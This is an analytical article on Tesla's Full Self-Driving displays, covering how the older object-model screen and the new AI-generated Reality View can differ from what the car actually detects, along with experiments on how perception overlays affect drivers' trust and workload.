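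Tesla North's *Tesla FSD to Get New Visualizations for Emergency Vehicles, Buses, and More* (2025) reported that by October 2025 a hacker known as greentheonly had found additional models in the firmware that were not yet live. They included a train, a tram, an ambulance, a stroller, a person in a wheelchair and a European-style semi truck. TeslaMagz listed only the semi truck as live from software version 2026.14.

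The parking graphics are simpler. Cars with ultrasonic sensors display an arc in the direction of a nearby obstacle, which changes from gray to yellow to red as the obstacle gets closer. The arc shows direction and distance but does not identify the object. Tesla stopped fitting these sensors in 2022 and later introduced a parking aid that reconstructs nearby surfaces in 3D from camera images. A gray "P" on the instrument panel means the car has found a space it can park in.

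### What the lines and colors mean

Tesla says highlighted objects are the ones FSD is "actively controlling for." Cristovao's guide, last updated in September 2022, gives more detail.

| On the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Blue line ahead of the car | The planned path, in darker blue up to the faded stretch where the car will stop |
| Lane filled in blue | The car is changing lanes |
| Blue vehicle | It is in the planned path, or soon will be |
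| Dark gray vehicle | The lead vehicle, which the software uses to help choose its own path |
| Red vehicle or pedestrian | The car is approaching too quickly |
| Red line along the road | The road edge, which limits where the car can drive |
| Red stop line | The car is approaching a stop sign or red light |
| Chevrons in the lane | The car is slowing because its lane is moving much faster than the lanes beside it |

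The highlights connect an action to a reason, which partly fills a gap that most object-model displays would have under the SAT model. A driver who feels the car slow down and sees one parked van turn blue has a fair idea why the car slowed. However, Cristovao lists no graphic that shows where other road users are likely to go or how sure the software is about an object.

Drivers also have to learn what the colors and symbols mean. Red marks both an ordinary curb and an imminent collision. The chevrons can confuse even careful readers, because Tesla explains in its manual that similar blue arrows mean traffic ahead is slowing.

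Many of the graphics are approximations. The screen shows every traffic light with three lamps, even if the real one has a different number, and may use the same graphic for the flashing lights at a railroad crossing. The dog model is also used for other animals of about that size. Construction barrels appear as cones. A stop line can appear where none is painted on the road. These simplifications are mostly harmless, but they add to the mismatches that a driver has to learn to ignore.

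The Model X edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* confirms that the blue line represents the driving path, and Cristovao says its shading shows where the car will stop. But Tesla also tells Model S owners never to predict where FSD will stop or continue through an intersection. These statements are consistent if the line shows only the software's current plan, which may change or be wrong. Even then, a driver has little reason to look at a planned stopping point except to predict where the car will stop.

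The car may not be able to handle every object that its display draws. The display has graphics for open doors and debris, but Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists both among the situations that may need the driver's intervention. In the same document, Tesla says the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions look normal.

Manuals and release notes record what a symbol is supposed to mean, but they can't show whether owners know that meaning, how often they look at the symbol, or whether it makes them brake sooner. Someone who has never read Cristovao's guide may notice that a few of the cars are blue without knowing why.

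### Screens from other makers

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver. Their cabin screens show passengers the surrounding road users, the route and short messages about what the car is doing. The display's main use is to help passengers understand the ride and feel reassured.

General Motors gives a supervising driver much less to look at. The most prominent signal in its Super Cruise system is a light bar on the steering wheel, which is green while the system steers and red when the driver must take over. Ford's BlueCruise shows that hands-free driving is active with text and blue lighting on the instrument cluster, which Ford has said color-blind drivers can also read. Because these signals show only who is steering, they can't reveal that the car has missed a pedestrian, but they also don't give the driver the impression that it has detected everyone at the crossing.

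Chinese makers such as XPeng, like Tesla, use large surround scenes filled with stock images of vehicles and pedestrians. These scenes give drivers more to check against the road than a light bar does, but also more that could falsely reassure them. A maker's choice of one of these designs is not evidence that drivers understand it.

### The train and other drawing errors

When the screen is wrong, the software may have missed the object, or it may have detected the object but had no 3D model that fits. Owners' videos of trains show how hard it is to tell which happened. The car may still drive correctly in either case.

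In September 2022, a Tesla owner waiting at a crossing filmed the center screen showing a freight train as a row of semi-trucks. *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display* (Ali, 2022) reported that Musk agreed the error needed fixing. In a January 2025 video described by Futurism (2025), a Model Y at a crossing displayed the train first as semi-trailers and then as very long cars, which grew, flickered in and out of view and sometimes appeared off the track. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Duped Into Thinking Trains Are Actually Big Cars* found similar clips going back to 2023.

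The software clearly registered large moving objects at the crossing, so a complete failure to detect the train is the least likely explanation. The lack of a train model explains much more. Cristovao's 2022 guide lists seven vehicle types, from motorcycles to buses, but no train. The vehicles look stretched because Tesla fits each model to the object's measured size. If the software labels a freight car as a sedan, and the freight car is three times as long as a sedan, the display shows a sedan three times the normal length. TeslaMagz expected the train model in the firmware to replace the row of trucks.

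But the lack of a train model doesn't explain the flicker. If the software had recognized one train and had no picture of it, the screen could have shown a steady substitute. The changing types and lengths suggest that the software was dividing the train into road vehicles differently from moment to moment. Futurism acknowledged that the fault might be only in the graphics, and the video can't rule that out. The evidence best supports the explanation that the software detected an obstacle but misidentified its type and measured it inconsistently, and that the display had no train model to show.

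Teslarati (2022) reported on a talk about Tesla's occupancy networks, which detect obstacles in general so that the car can avoid them. The car can therefore stop for a train without identifying it as one. Recognizing trains still matters, because the car must never cross through a gap between two freight cars, even though it may be able to cross between two trucks.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 report establishes whether the driver or the software had stopped the car. The software also may not handle crossings well. Six FSD users told NBC News about problems at rail crossings, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025), and Electrek (2026) reported that a federal investigation of FSD covers such failures. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office complained about flashing signals that the software did not recognize, a problem that a better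 picture of a train on the display would not fix.

In 2022, a follower of Musk's suggested that Tesla's display draw trailer-like objects as train cars when they are on a railroad track. Musk called this a "fair point". The rule would correct the picture without changing the detector. Drivers would see a more accurate scene, but it would no longer show them that the detector was mistaking trains for trucks.

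Flicker can also come from the drawing code. For years, other cars on Tesla's screen trembled, jumped and rotated unrealistically. The movement became smooth in October 2024. Klender (2024) reported in *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* that Ashok Elluswamy, who then directed Tesla's Autopilot software, attributed the change to fixing "a four year old bug in the rendering". If he was right, owners who blamed the trembling on unreliable detection were mistaken. Owners who learned to ignore it may also have learned to ignore flicker that came from the detector.

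His explanation is plausible, but it is one sentence from the person responsible for the software. The same release replaced more than 300,000 lines of older code, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the bug fix. The stretched train appeared three months later, so this bug probably didn't cause it unless that car was running old software.

The source of other mismatches is clearer. Cars running FSD Beta reacted to speed bumps for several releases before Tesla showed them on the display. In 2022 the software could reportedly detect emergency vehicles that the screen did not yet show. Mailboxes sometimes appeared as traffic cones, so the software had detected something but either misclassified it or drawn it with the closest available model. Cristovao doesn't report how the cars drove around the mailboxes.

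These cases can't be used to estimate how often the display is wrong, because owners film errors such as a train shown as a line of limousines, not the thousands of sedans shown correctly. Objects the display misses are probably underrepresented too, since an empty patch of screen isn't interesting to film.

### Where the displayed objects come from

Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network with version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024. The display still showed owners the same kind of picture. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision conference, Elluswamy (2025) said that the network takes in camera video, the route and the car's speed, and that it no longer detects vehicles or road boundaries as a separate step.

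Elluswamy called the older design's handover of an object list from perception to planning ill-defined and said it could lose critical information, including how uncertain the software was. An object-model display relies on much the same list, so if the list omitted information the planner needed, it probably also omits information a driver would need to understand why the car just moved.

Elluswamy's video clips show how a sensible maneuver can look like an error on the display. In one, the car waits until the last of several chickens has crossed the road. In another, it reverses and goes around some geese that are standing still. In a third, it moves onto the oncoming side of the road to avoid a puddle. Cristovao's 2022 guide has only one animal model, the dog, and no graphic for a puddle. A screen with only those graphics would show the car in the third clip swerving toward the oncoming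 lane for no visible reason. Elluswamy picked clips in which the car did well, so they don't show how often it does.

Elluswamy said that engineers can still prompt the network to predict 3D occupancy, other objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. These outputs help with debugging, and training on them can help the network learn the right actions. But he called them auxiliary and said that only the control actions matter in the car. He did not say which outputs, if any, were used to draw the driving display.

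In November 2026, Tesla began to release the AI-generated Reality View. Its release notes, reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), describe the change as "replacing explicit model signals with a single end-to-end visualization" that needs less computing in total. The older display therefore used explicit signals, presumably lists of objects, lanes and lights. If dropping them saved computing, the car had probably been producing at least some of them mainly for the screen. Tesla doesn't specify whether they came from a branch of the driving network or from a separate network, and that determines how closely errors on the screen would have matched errors in the driving.

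In its 2026 manual, Tesla still tells owners that a highlighted object is one that FSD is controlling for. The planner in the older design could supply that information directly, but with an end-to-end network the highlight may be only an estimate. Neither the manual nor Elluswamy's talk gives a figure for how often the highlighted car is the one that made the Tesla slow down.

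## Tesla's AI-generated Reality View

On November 21, 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to owners in its Early Access Program. The update replaced the driving display with Reality View, which looks like video from a drone flying just above and behind the car. The older display placed stock vehicle models between lane lines, while the new one shows trees, curbs and the fronts of the buildings along the street. The car has no camera in that position, so a generative neural network generates the picture from the car's camera footage.

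The result resembles a video game. Autotypos' *Tesla FSD v15*, a Greek article, explains that a game already stores the road, buildings and vehicles as a digital world and can show it from any position. But Tesla's software has only the views from the car's cameras, and has to work out what the street would look like from a position where the car has no camera.

Drivers can rotate the virtual camera by dragging a finger across the screen. When the car reverses, the camera moves to the front of the car to show the area behind it, as the reviewer for Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) found in a parking lot. The display also previews maneuvers. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* lists pins, blue lines and chevron arrows, and Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a floating arrow that marks the exit the car will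 take from a roundabout.

### The release so far

Few Tesla owners had Reality View in early December. Version 15 needs Tesla's newer onboard computer (AI4, or Hardware 4). According to Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat*, the first wave went to newer Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, while European cars were still running version 14. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reported on December 3 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, but that number includes owners of older cars that will never receive version 15. Tesla planned a wide release later in December.

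The first revision, version 15.0.2, began reaching cars on December 1. The Chinese report *特斯拉 FSD v15.0.2 开启推送，有望优化泊车功能*, from IT之家, found the revision's release notes almost identical to the previous ones. Tesla was working on the display's lag and on a purple tint that often appears at night, but IT之家 could not confirm that the revision fixed either.

### How the network produces the picture

Musk described the mechanism in posts on X, which Teslarati summarized in *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026). The description and all its numbers come from Tesla and have not been independently confirmed.

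- A shared network, the Universal Vision Encoder, turns the camera video into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the scene compactly. It runs 18 times a second.
- A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (adjustable values set in training) reads the recent sequence of features and outputs driving actions.
- A separate diffusion model with about 1 billion parameters reads the same features and produces the picture.

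A diffusion model learns to make images by removing random noise from them. Reality View's model adds noise to the previous image on the screen, then removes it using the newest features as a guide, so buildings and cars carry over from one image to the next. Musk called the in-car model a "conditional mean-flow model", a variant that can turn noise into a finished image in very few steps. He also called it a much smaller version of Tesla's world model, a network that simulates driving scenes and that Tesla uses to generate synthetic training data.

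The model produces eight images at a time and shows them at 36 frames per second. Musk said this uses half of one TRIP, the accelerator unit that runs neural networks on the AI4 chip. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports that the chip has three such units, so the model would use about a sixth of their combined capacity.

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD’s Reality View will get a ‘point and go’ feature soon* (2026) contradicts Musk's account, stating that the same model steers the car and produces the view. Musk's account is more detailed and comes from inside the company, so it is more reliable. The difference matters to drivers because a picture from the driving model would be more direct evidence of what affects the steering and braking.

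### How the picture and the driving can disagree

If Musk's account is right, what Reality View shows can fail to match the driving in the same ways as any separate display output of an end-to-end network. The possibilities below are inferences from the design, and nobody has yet tested them on the software.

**The picture may omit something the driving model uses.** DonanımHaber likewise warns that the car may have perceived an object or sign that never appears on the screen.

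According to Auto.cz, the picture may include details that the driving model does not use, such as a reflection in a shop window or a pedestrian crossing.

Both models may fail together. If the shared encoder does not capture a pedestrian, the driving model cannot brake for that person and the picture model cannot draw them. The pedestrian's absence from the picture would then correctly show that the system had missed them, but the driver would have to notice it in what otherwise looks like footage of an empty sidewalk.

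The driving model and the picture model share an encoder, so some failures affect both, which makes a gap in the picture more useful as a warning. However, the separate picture model also adds gaps unrelated to the driving, and these reduce that usefulness. The launch coverage contains no figures on which effect is larger.

### Why a generated view tends to err plausibly

When a figure flickers on an object-model display, the driver can at least see that the detection is uncertain. A generative model has to fill in the whole image, and it is trained to produce pictures that look like real streets. Where the features are ambiguous, the easiest way to produce a realistic picture is to draw what usually appears in such a place, which along most of a street is an empty sidewalk.

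Starting from the previous image adds to the effect. If the model adds only a little noise, most of the old image remains, so the scene is steady but a mistake can persist from one image to the next. With more noise, the model corrects mistakes sooner, but textures and edges shimmer. Musk did not say how much noise Tesla uses. Reusing the previous image is a form of smoothing, but unlike a tracker, it has no fixed limit on missed frames.

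The viewpoint can also mislead drivers. Suppose a parked van hides a child from every camera on the car. On an object-model display, the ground behind the van is blank, and most drivers will understand that blank ground means little. In Reality View, the virtual camera appears to look down on that ground from above the van's roof, so the picture model has to generate something there, probably more street. A driver could easily believe they were seeing the area behind the van, even though no camera had captured it.

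An AI-generated view like Tesla's can show a person whom no camera recorded. Auto.cz compares Reality View to camera footage projected onto three-dimensional shapes, which makes the picture sound more dependable than it is. Projection can stretch or smear footage, but it can't add a person.

The table lists the likely differences. The entries for the generated view are inferences from how such models work, except for the one on signs, which is based on reviewers' observations.

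| Situation | Object-model display | Generated view |
|---|---|---|
| The software barely registers a pedestrian | The figure blinks on and off | A blurred person, or an unbroken stretch of sidewalk |
| A van hides the ground behind it | Blank ground | An invented but believable piece of street |
| The cameras lose an object briefly | The figure stays for a set number of frames, then vanishes | The object lingers from earlier images or melts into the background |
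| The object has no stock 3D model, such as a train | A stretched substitute, or nothing | Probably something that looks like a train |
| A road sign | An icon of the sign the software recognized | A sign shape with lettering that may be unreadable |

The new display has an advantage in showing trains and puddles because a generated view doesn't depend on a library of 3D models. If it draws a puddle that the car swerves around, the driver can see a possible reason for the swerve, although the picture doesn't prove that the puddle caused it.

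### The faults that early users saw

Lag is the most frequently reported fault. Teslarati's reviewer said the picture trailed the view through the windshield by a fraction of a second, and TechRadar estimated about one second. Neither described a measurement. Musk's numbers fit the shorter estimate better. Eight images at 36 per second last 0.22 seconds. Musk also said the model spreads its work over four cycles, and at 18 cycles per second these take 0.22 seconds too. If the model finishes each batch of eight images before showing it, the camera data behind an image would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds old when the image appears. The encoder and the screen would add to that delay.

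At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the picture is behind by these distances:

| Lag | Distance the car travels | After the 35% cut that Musk plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 5 m | 3.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 6.5 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 13 m |

The distances double for an oncoming car at the same speed, so with a one-second lag the car would be 40 meters closer than the picture shows. A driver who relied on Reality View to spot a sudden hazard could see it half a second late, a delay about as long as the braking interruption that caused a collision in the case study by Salay and colleagues.

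Musk blamed the lag on limited computing power. He plans to reduce the lag by feeding newer encoder features into the later layers of the picture model while it is still generating the image, so that the finished image reflects more recent camera data. New hardware won't help soon, since Musk has said Tesla's next chip, with about 12 times the computing power, will go into its humanoid robots while the cars stay on AI4.

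Small details are unstable too. The Italian article *Tesla FSD v15*, from TecnoAndroid, reports that curbs and lane lines sometimes look deformed or seem to shift from moment to moment. Motorimagazine, also Italian, reports the same warping and a weaker response to taps and swipes. Teslarati found the textures of grass, trees and buildings impressive, but saw them change as the car moved. A generated view can therefore also flicker, though more in edges and surfaces than through whole objects appearing and disappearing.

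When a curb bends on the display, the error may come entirely from the picture model, while the driving model has the curb in the right place. A driver could still reasonably worry, since the curb limits where the car can go. Owners who see many harmless bends will probably learn to ignore them, as they may have learned to ignore the trembling cars on the older display.

Signs show most clearly that the picture is separate from the driving. Autotypos reports that their lettering is sometimes unclear in the picture, and notes that a badly drawn sign doesn't show whether FSD read the real one correctly. Teslarati's reviewer could tell from the signs that the picture was synthetic. He also found that version 15 correctly handled two stop signs marked "Except Right Turn", which version 14 had rarely managed. He judged from how the car drove that the software was reading signs.

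### What people think they are seeing

Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) makes the strongest criticism of the new display. It argues that the generated images don't replace the data visualization that FSD used to show, and it cites owners who say they are unsure which objects the car detects. It also points to glitches and scale errors in owners' videos.

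The article includes a post from a user who wrote that FSD 15 "can see chain link fence and power lines". The picture apparently contained them, so the encoder's features probably carried some sign of them, unless the picture model added them because such streets usually have them. Either way, the picture doesn't show that the driving model would steer around a fence. A viewer of the older display could also assume that the car would respond to everything shown, but a stock figure at least looks like a symbol. A realistic picture of the fence looks like a recording, so viewers have little reason to ask what it leaves out.

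BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* suggests that Reality View can help owners understand how their vehicle perceives the world. In TechRadar's view, its main aim was to give drivers confidence that the car sees the world correctly. If owners take the display as showing what the car perceives, it could raise their trust without giving them better evidence of what the car can do.

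Jalopnik's comparison slightly overrates the older display, whose stock figures may already have had only a loose connection to the car's decisions. Drivers still lose information with the new view, because a stock figure meant that some part of the software had registered an object of a particular type, and a patch of pixels that looks like a pedestrian has no such definite meaning. Reviewers of Reality View describe lines, arrows and pins, which relate to the car's own plan. If Tesla has dropped the old highlights on other vehicles, drivers have lost the display's main clue to why the car is slowing.

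### Seeing and controlling the plan

Tesla says that Reality View lets drivers "see & control what FSD is planning to do." Reviewers mostly support the claim that drivers can see the plan. Autotypos describes two side streets a few meters apart on the right, where a spoken instruction to turn right doesn't tell the driver which one the car will take. An arrow over the correct street shows this before the steering wheel moves. Auto.cz considers this preview more important than the realistic scenery, because a driver who sees an unwanted maneuver coming can stop it sooner. Experiments with path previews give better evidence on whether drivers do stop such maneuvers sooner.

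Lag also matters less for the arrows than for the scenery. An arrow showing a turn six seconds ahead is still useful if it appears half a second late, but the same delay is too long for a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The arrows must also draw on the car's route or plan in some way, so they are probably a better guide to its behavior than the generated street around them. When Musk described the picture model, he did not say how the arrows get into the image.

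An arrow can leave out much of the planned path. On one of his first drives with version 15, Teslarati's reviewer was startled when the car steered slightly to the right before turning left. An arrow pointing left would have been correct, but only an accurate planned path could have prepared him for the swing.

The claim about control was premature. Nedelea recounts a 25-minute drive by Tesla owner Sawyer Merritt, who could see which parking space FSD had picked, but nothing happened when he tapped another one. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and engage FSD again. On November 27, Musk promised an update within one or two weeks that would let drivers point at a spot in Reality View and have the car go there. On December 3, IT之家 could not confirm that version 15.0.2 included the feature.

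Errors in the generated picture will matter more if drivers point at it to choose a parking space. In a car moving through a parking lot at 2 m/s, a one-second lag shifts the scene by 2 meters, most of the width of a space. Tesla can correct for a known lag, and the driving model should keep the car out of a space that it detects as occupied. But a driver may choose a space because the picture shows it empty, and then watch the picture instead of the actual space.

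Parking is also where owners report the most benefit. The reviewer for Teslarati uses Reality View when he drives out manually from between two bulky vehicles and can't see in both directions. A camera at the end of the car has a view past a neighboring van before the driver does, so the picture may contain real information he lacks. But it may also show invented street. The picture is also delayed, and a car approaching at 10 m/s covers 5 meters in half a second. The ordinary camera image is safer here because it can't fill a hidden area with empty road.

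The same update changed the car's camera-based attention monitoring. According to Tesla's release notes, reprinted by Freedom Bunker, the company extended the monitoring to more drivers in hats and sunglasses but made it less strict in higher-speed driving profiles. Some drivers therefore got a more absorbing screen and more freedom to look at it in the same week. Eye-tracking studies have so far covered older displays.

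No controlled study of drivers using Reality View appears in news coverage up to early December 2026. The available judgments come from journalists and from early-access owners, who are likely to be more enthusiastic and better informed than most owners. Comparing owners' behavior before and after the update wouldn't isolate the effect of Reality View. Tesla claims that version 15 also improved its critical intervention rate 25-fold, but hasn't published the starting figure. Drivers might therefore intervene less often because the car drives better, because the picture reassures them, or both.

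## Experiments that overlay what the car detects

Researchers have run controlled experiments on simpler displays than Reality View. Participants ride in a simulated or filmed car that seems to drive itself. The researchers show them the detected objects either on a separate screen or as an overlay, a graphic that seems to sit on the road users. Questionnaires then measure trust, workload and how well people feel they understand the situation.

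### A miniature world and a chauffeur

In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues seated 30 people, one at a time, in a Volkswagen parked in a garage and projected videos of city driving on the wall ahead. A clear pane on the hood reflected a tablet, so the graphics seemed to float in front of the windshield. Each person watched three seven-minute drives with a different display for each. One display was a miniature 3D model of the road, based on Tesla's display of the time, with added city features such as intersections. Another was a cartoon chauffeur who looked at the same objects and traffic lights. The baseline showed only turn-signal arrows.

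The researchers expected participants to trust the chauffeur more than the miniature world, because people are used to trusting a human driver. Immediately after each drive, trust on a scale from 0 to 4 averaged 2.9 for the miniature world, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the arrows, but these differences were not statistically significant. Perceived safety did differ, at 3.0 for the miniature world and 2.4 for the arrows. When participants rated all three displays side by side at the end, they rated the miniature world significantly higher on trust too, and 18 of the 30 wanted it in their own car.

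Later papers usually cite this study as showing that a miniature world raises trust. The evidence for that comes mainly from the side-by-side ratings, where people can see what the researchers varied and may assume that the more elaborate display should score higher. A car owner uses only one display, so the ratings after single drives are closer to real use, although 30 people may be too few to confirm a half-point difference.

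The researchers animated the displays to match each video, so nobody saw a detector fail. Even so, participants disagreed about whether they wanted a display. Some felt safer when they could see that the car had recognized the situation, and others felt safer without a display.

### Circles above pedestrians

Colley, Bräuner and colleagues at Ulm University later showed people more of what the software had worked out. In *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (2020), 15 people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode through a simulated city five times, for five minutes each. One drive had no display. In the other four, a circle marked each nearby pedestrian, either above the person's head, as on an augmented-reality windshield, or on a tablet in the center of the dashboard. In the simpler versions, the circle's color showed only whether the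 software had recognized the pedestrian's intention. In the fuller versions, it also showed whether the person intended to cross or stay on the sidewalk.

Average trust rose from 3.86 without a display to 5.33 with the fuller windshield version, the only one that scored significantly higher than no display. That version also had the lowest workload, 3.0 on a 20-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the simpler tablet version. One participant complained of having to search the street for the person shown on the tablet, sometimes without enough time to find them. In the final ranking, the simpler tablet version did no better than no display. The tablet results are more relevant to current cars, because production cars show large street scenes on screens inside the car.

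Participants also estimated how far away the car could detect pedestrians. The simulated car detected everyone within 35 meters. On the study's answer scale, the average guess was about 24 meters without a display and about 33 meters with the simpler tablet version, a significant improvement even though people disliked that display.

The car in this simulation never failed to detect a nearby pedestrian. One participant concluded that once the software has recognized a pedestrian's intention, the user usually "does not have to worry about the pedestrian." That was reasonable here, but it would be over-trust in a car that mispredicts. Colley and colleagues called for repeating the experiment with a display that fails.

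### Coloring the whole scene

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, used it to tint road users and signs, first in a simulation and then in real footage.

In the simulation, 32 people watched five clips online, each about 50 seconds long. The coloring was perfect. With both road users and signs tinted on the windshield, trust averaged 5.17, compared with 4.29 without a display, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Self-rated situation awareness rose significantly, from 16.3 to 19.6. The score comes from a questionnaire that combines three ratings:

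situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much attention the person feels able to give it.

Neither tablet version significantly improved trust or situation awareness compared with no display. Workload was higher with the tablet than with the windshield. Adding signs to the road users made the windshield version easier to use and the tablet version harder. Colley and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort of matching each item on the tablet to the street. This suggests that adding objects to a center screen can make it harder to use in a way that tests of windshield overlays don't show.

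For the second experiment, the researchers filmed a busy drive of 3 minutes and 37 seconds through Ulm and colored the video with one of the best segmentation networks of the time. The network made mistakes and its colors flickered. The researchers kept the flicker to convey uncertainty. Forty-one people watched the video with and without the coloring.

| Average rating | Without coloring | With coloring |
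|---|---|---|
| Self-rated situation awareness | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Only the rise in situation awareness was significant, with a medium effect size of 0.53. The increase came from higher ratings of understanding and attention supply. Nobody asked participants where a particular pedestrian had been, so it is unclear whether they noticed more or only felt better informed.

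Trust scores may have stayed the same because the coloring affected nobody, or because it reassured some people and worried others. One participant wrote that it revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and admitted having trusted the car too much without it. Yet on average, people rated the car's ability to recognize objects higher with the flickering overlay than without it. Showing a detector's errors therefore does not necessarily lower people's opinion of it.

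### Detections, predictions and the plan together

The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues tested whether showing each further stage of the software's work is useful. The researchers randomly assigned 216 participants to eight groups of about 27, one for each combination of three layers: colored detections, predictions about other road users, and the car's planned path. The prediction layer put circles above pedestrians and arrows ahead of other vehicles. A real network supplied the pedestrian predictions, including some wrong ones, but the researchers drew the vehicles' arrows and the planned path by hand.

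Everyone watched the same drive, so any difference in how people judged the car came from the graphics. The prediction layer had the clearest effects, which were mostly unfavorable.

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| The car recognizes all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognizes all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
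| The car steers well (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| There were too many graphics (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |

Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, a drop of about 0.43 standard deviations. Showing colored detections had no significant overall effect on trust or workload. Almost no combination of layers scored significantly better on any measure than having no display.

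Predictions probably added work because they are harder to check than detections. A viewer can see at a glance that a tinted shape is a pedestrian, but when a circle shows that she is predicted to cross, the viewer may make their own guess and compare the two. Colley and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the higher workload, and add that wrong predictions may have damaged people's opinion of the whole car. Such a halo effect, in which a judgment about one quality spreads to others, would explain why participants rated the steering lower even though it hadn't changed.

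The effect of one layer also depends on which others are shown. Adding the planned path made the reasons for the car's behavior less clear to people when the display had no colored detections, but clearer when it did. This makes sense, since people who see the path bend around an unmarked cyclist may wonder why, and highlighting the cyclist would show them the reason. Designers therefore can't work out the value of a display by evaluating each layer separately.

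No group saw error-free predictions, so the study can't show how much of the lower rating came from visible mistakes and how much from clutter. If people were reacting to the mistakes, they had learned something about the software's limits, but if clutter was responsible, a tidier display of the same flawed predictions might have restored their confidence without making the car any better.

Colley and colleagues interpret the high ratings without a display as over-trust. They thought it unlikely that people's trust was already calibrated, because participants reported only medium interest in automated cars and probably knew little about how they work. This is weak evidence of over-trust. The researchers filmed the drive from the passenger seat, so a person was presumably driving, and the network behind the overlay played no part in controlling the car. Viewers who saw a competent drive and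 rated it highly were right about what they had seen. The study shows that revealing a perception system's output can lower people's opinion of the car, but it can't show that the lower opinion was more accurate.

The smaller effects are also less certain, because the researchers tested more than two dozen measures and some will have reached significance by chance. The evidence that predictions affected perceived pedestrian recognition is much stronger (p < 0.001). Trust fell with the planned path, although a 2026 paper from the same research group cites this result as a rise.

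### Boxes and colors for remote assistants

A highly automated car that can't continue may stop and ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant watches the car's video in a control room and has to understand quickly why the car stopped. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether marking the detected objects helps assistants do this. The study came from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Chemnitz University of Technology.

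The 114 online participants came from a local research panel, LinkedIn and the researchers' acquaintances. Each watched seven animated scenes that ended with the car stopping, for example because a construction site blocked the road. One group saw plain video, while the others saw vehicles and pedestrians marked with boxes, filled in with solid color, or both. Brandt and colleagues call the coloring a saliency map, a term that usually refers to a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a network's output. The coloring shows only which pixels the software assigned to an object, although they argue that it shows why the software detected the object.

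The markings did not significantly affect understanding and predictability, which averaged between 3.08 and 3.18 on a five-point scale in all four groups. They also did not significantly affect trust, or self-rated situation awareness in any of the seven scenes.

The study was too small to rule out modest benefits. With 25 to 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The results do make a large gain in trust unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of boxes on trust, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of about 0.15.

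Complacency was the only measure that differed overall (p = 0.042), and the effect was small, explaining about 5% of the variation. The questionnaire measured attitudes toward monitoring automation and letting it take over work, not whether anyone stopped checking. Average scores were 2.75 with boxes, 2.82 with plain video, 3.03 with both markings and 3.14 with coloring alone. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two groups differed significantly.

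The paper's discussion reports that complacency was lowest with coloring and recommends further work on coloring partly for that reason, but coloring has the highest average in the results. The group sizes listed with the results also add up to 109, not 114. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the study does not reliably show which marking makes people more complacent.

Brandt and colleagues suggest that the scenes were too ordinary for the markings to help, and that participants didn't know how to interpret them. They cite related work in which markings improved situation awareness in fog and rain. Marking a pedestrian in clear daylight adds little to what the viewer can already see.

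### Letting an algorithm choose the display

Since people disagree about what they want to see, Jansen, Colley and colleagues developed OptiCarVis (2025), which adjusts a display to one person's ratings. It builds on Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each test is slow or expensive. The design has 16 adjustable settings, such as whether to color detected objects, how transparent the coloring is, and how large the planned path appears. The procedure works as follows:

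1. The participant takes a 33-second simulated ride with one combination of settings.
2. The participant rates trust, perceived safety, predictability, workload, acceptance and appearance.
3. A statistical model uses all the ratings so far to estimate how the person would rate untried combinations, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The algorithm picks a new combination that looks promising or that would teach the model a lot, and the cycle repeats.

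Because a change that improves one rating can worsen another, the algorithm searches for designs on the Pareto front, where no rating can improve without another getting worse. It can start from random settings, a design made by experts, or one made by the participant.

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) report that optimization did best in the 2025 single-session experiment, especially when it started from random settings, but that even satisfied users wanted to control the display themselves. They then examined whether a design that people like on the first day still suits them on the third.

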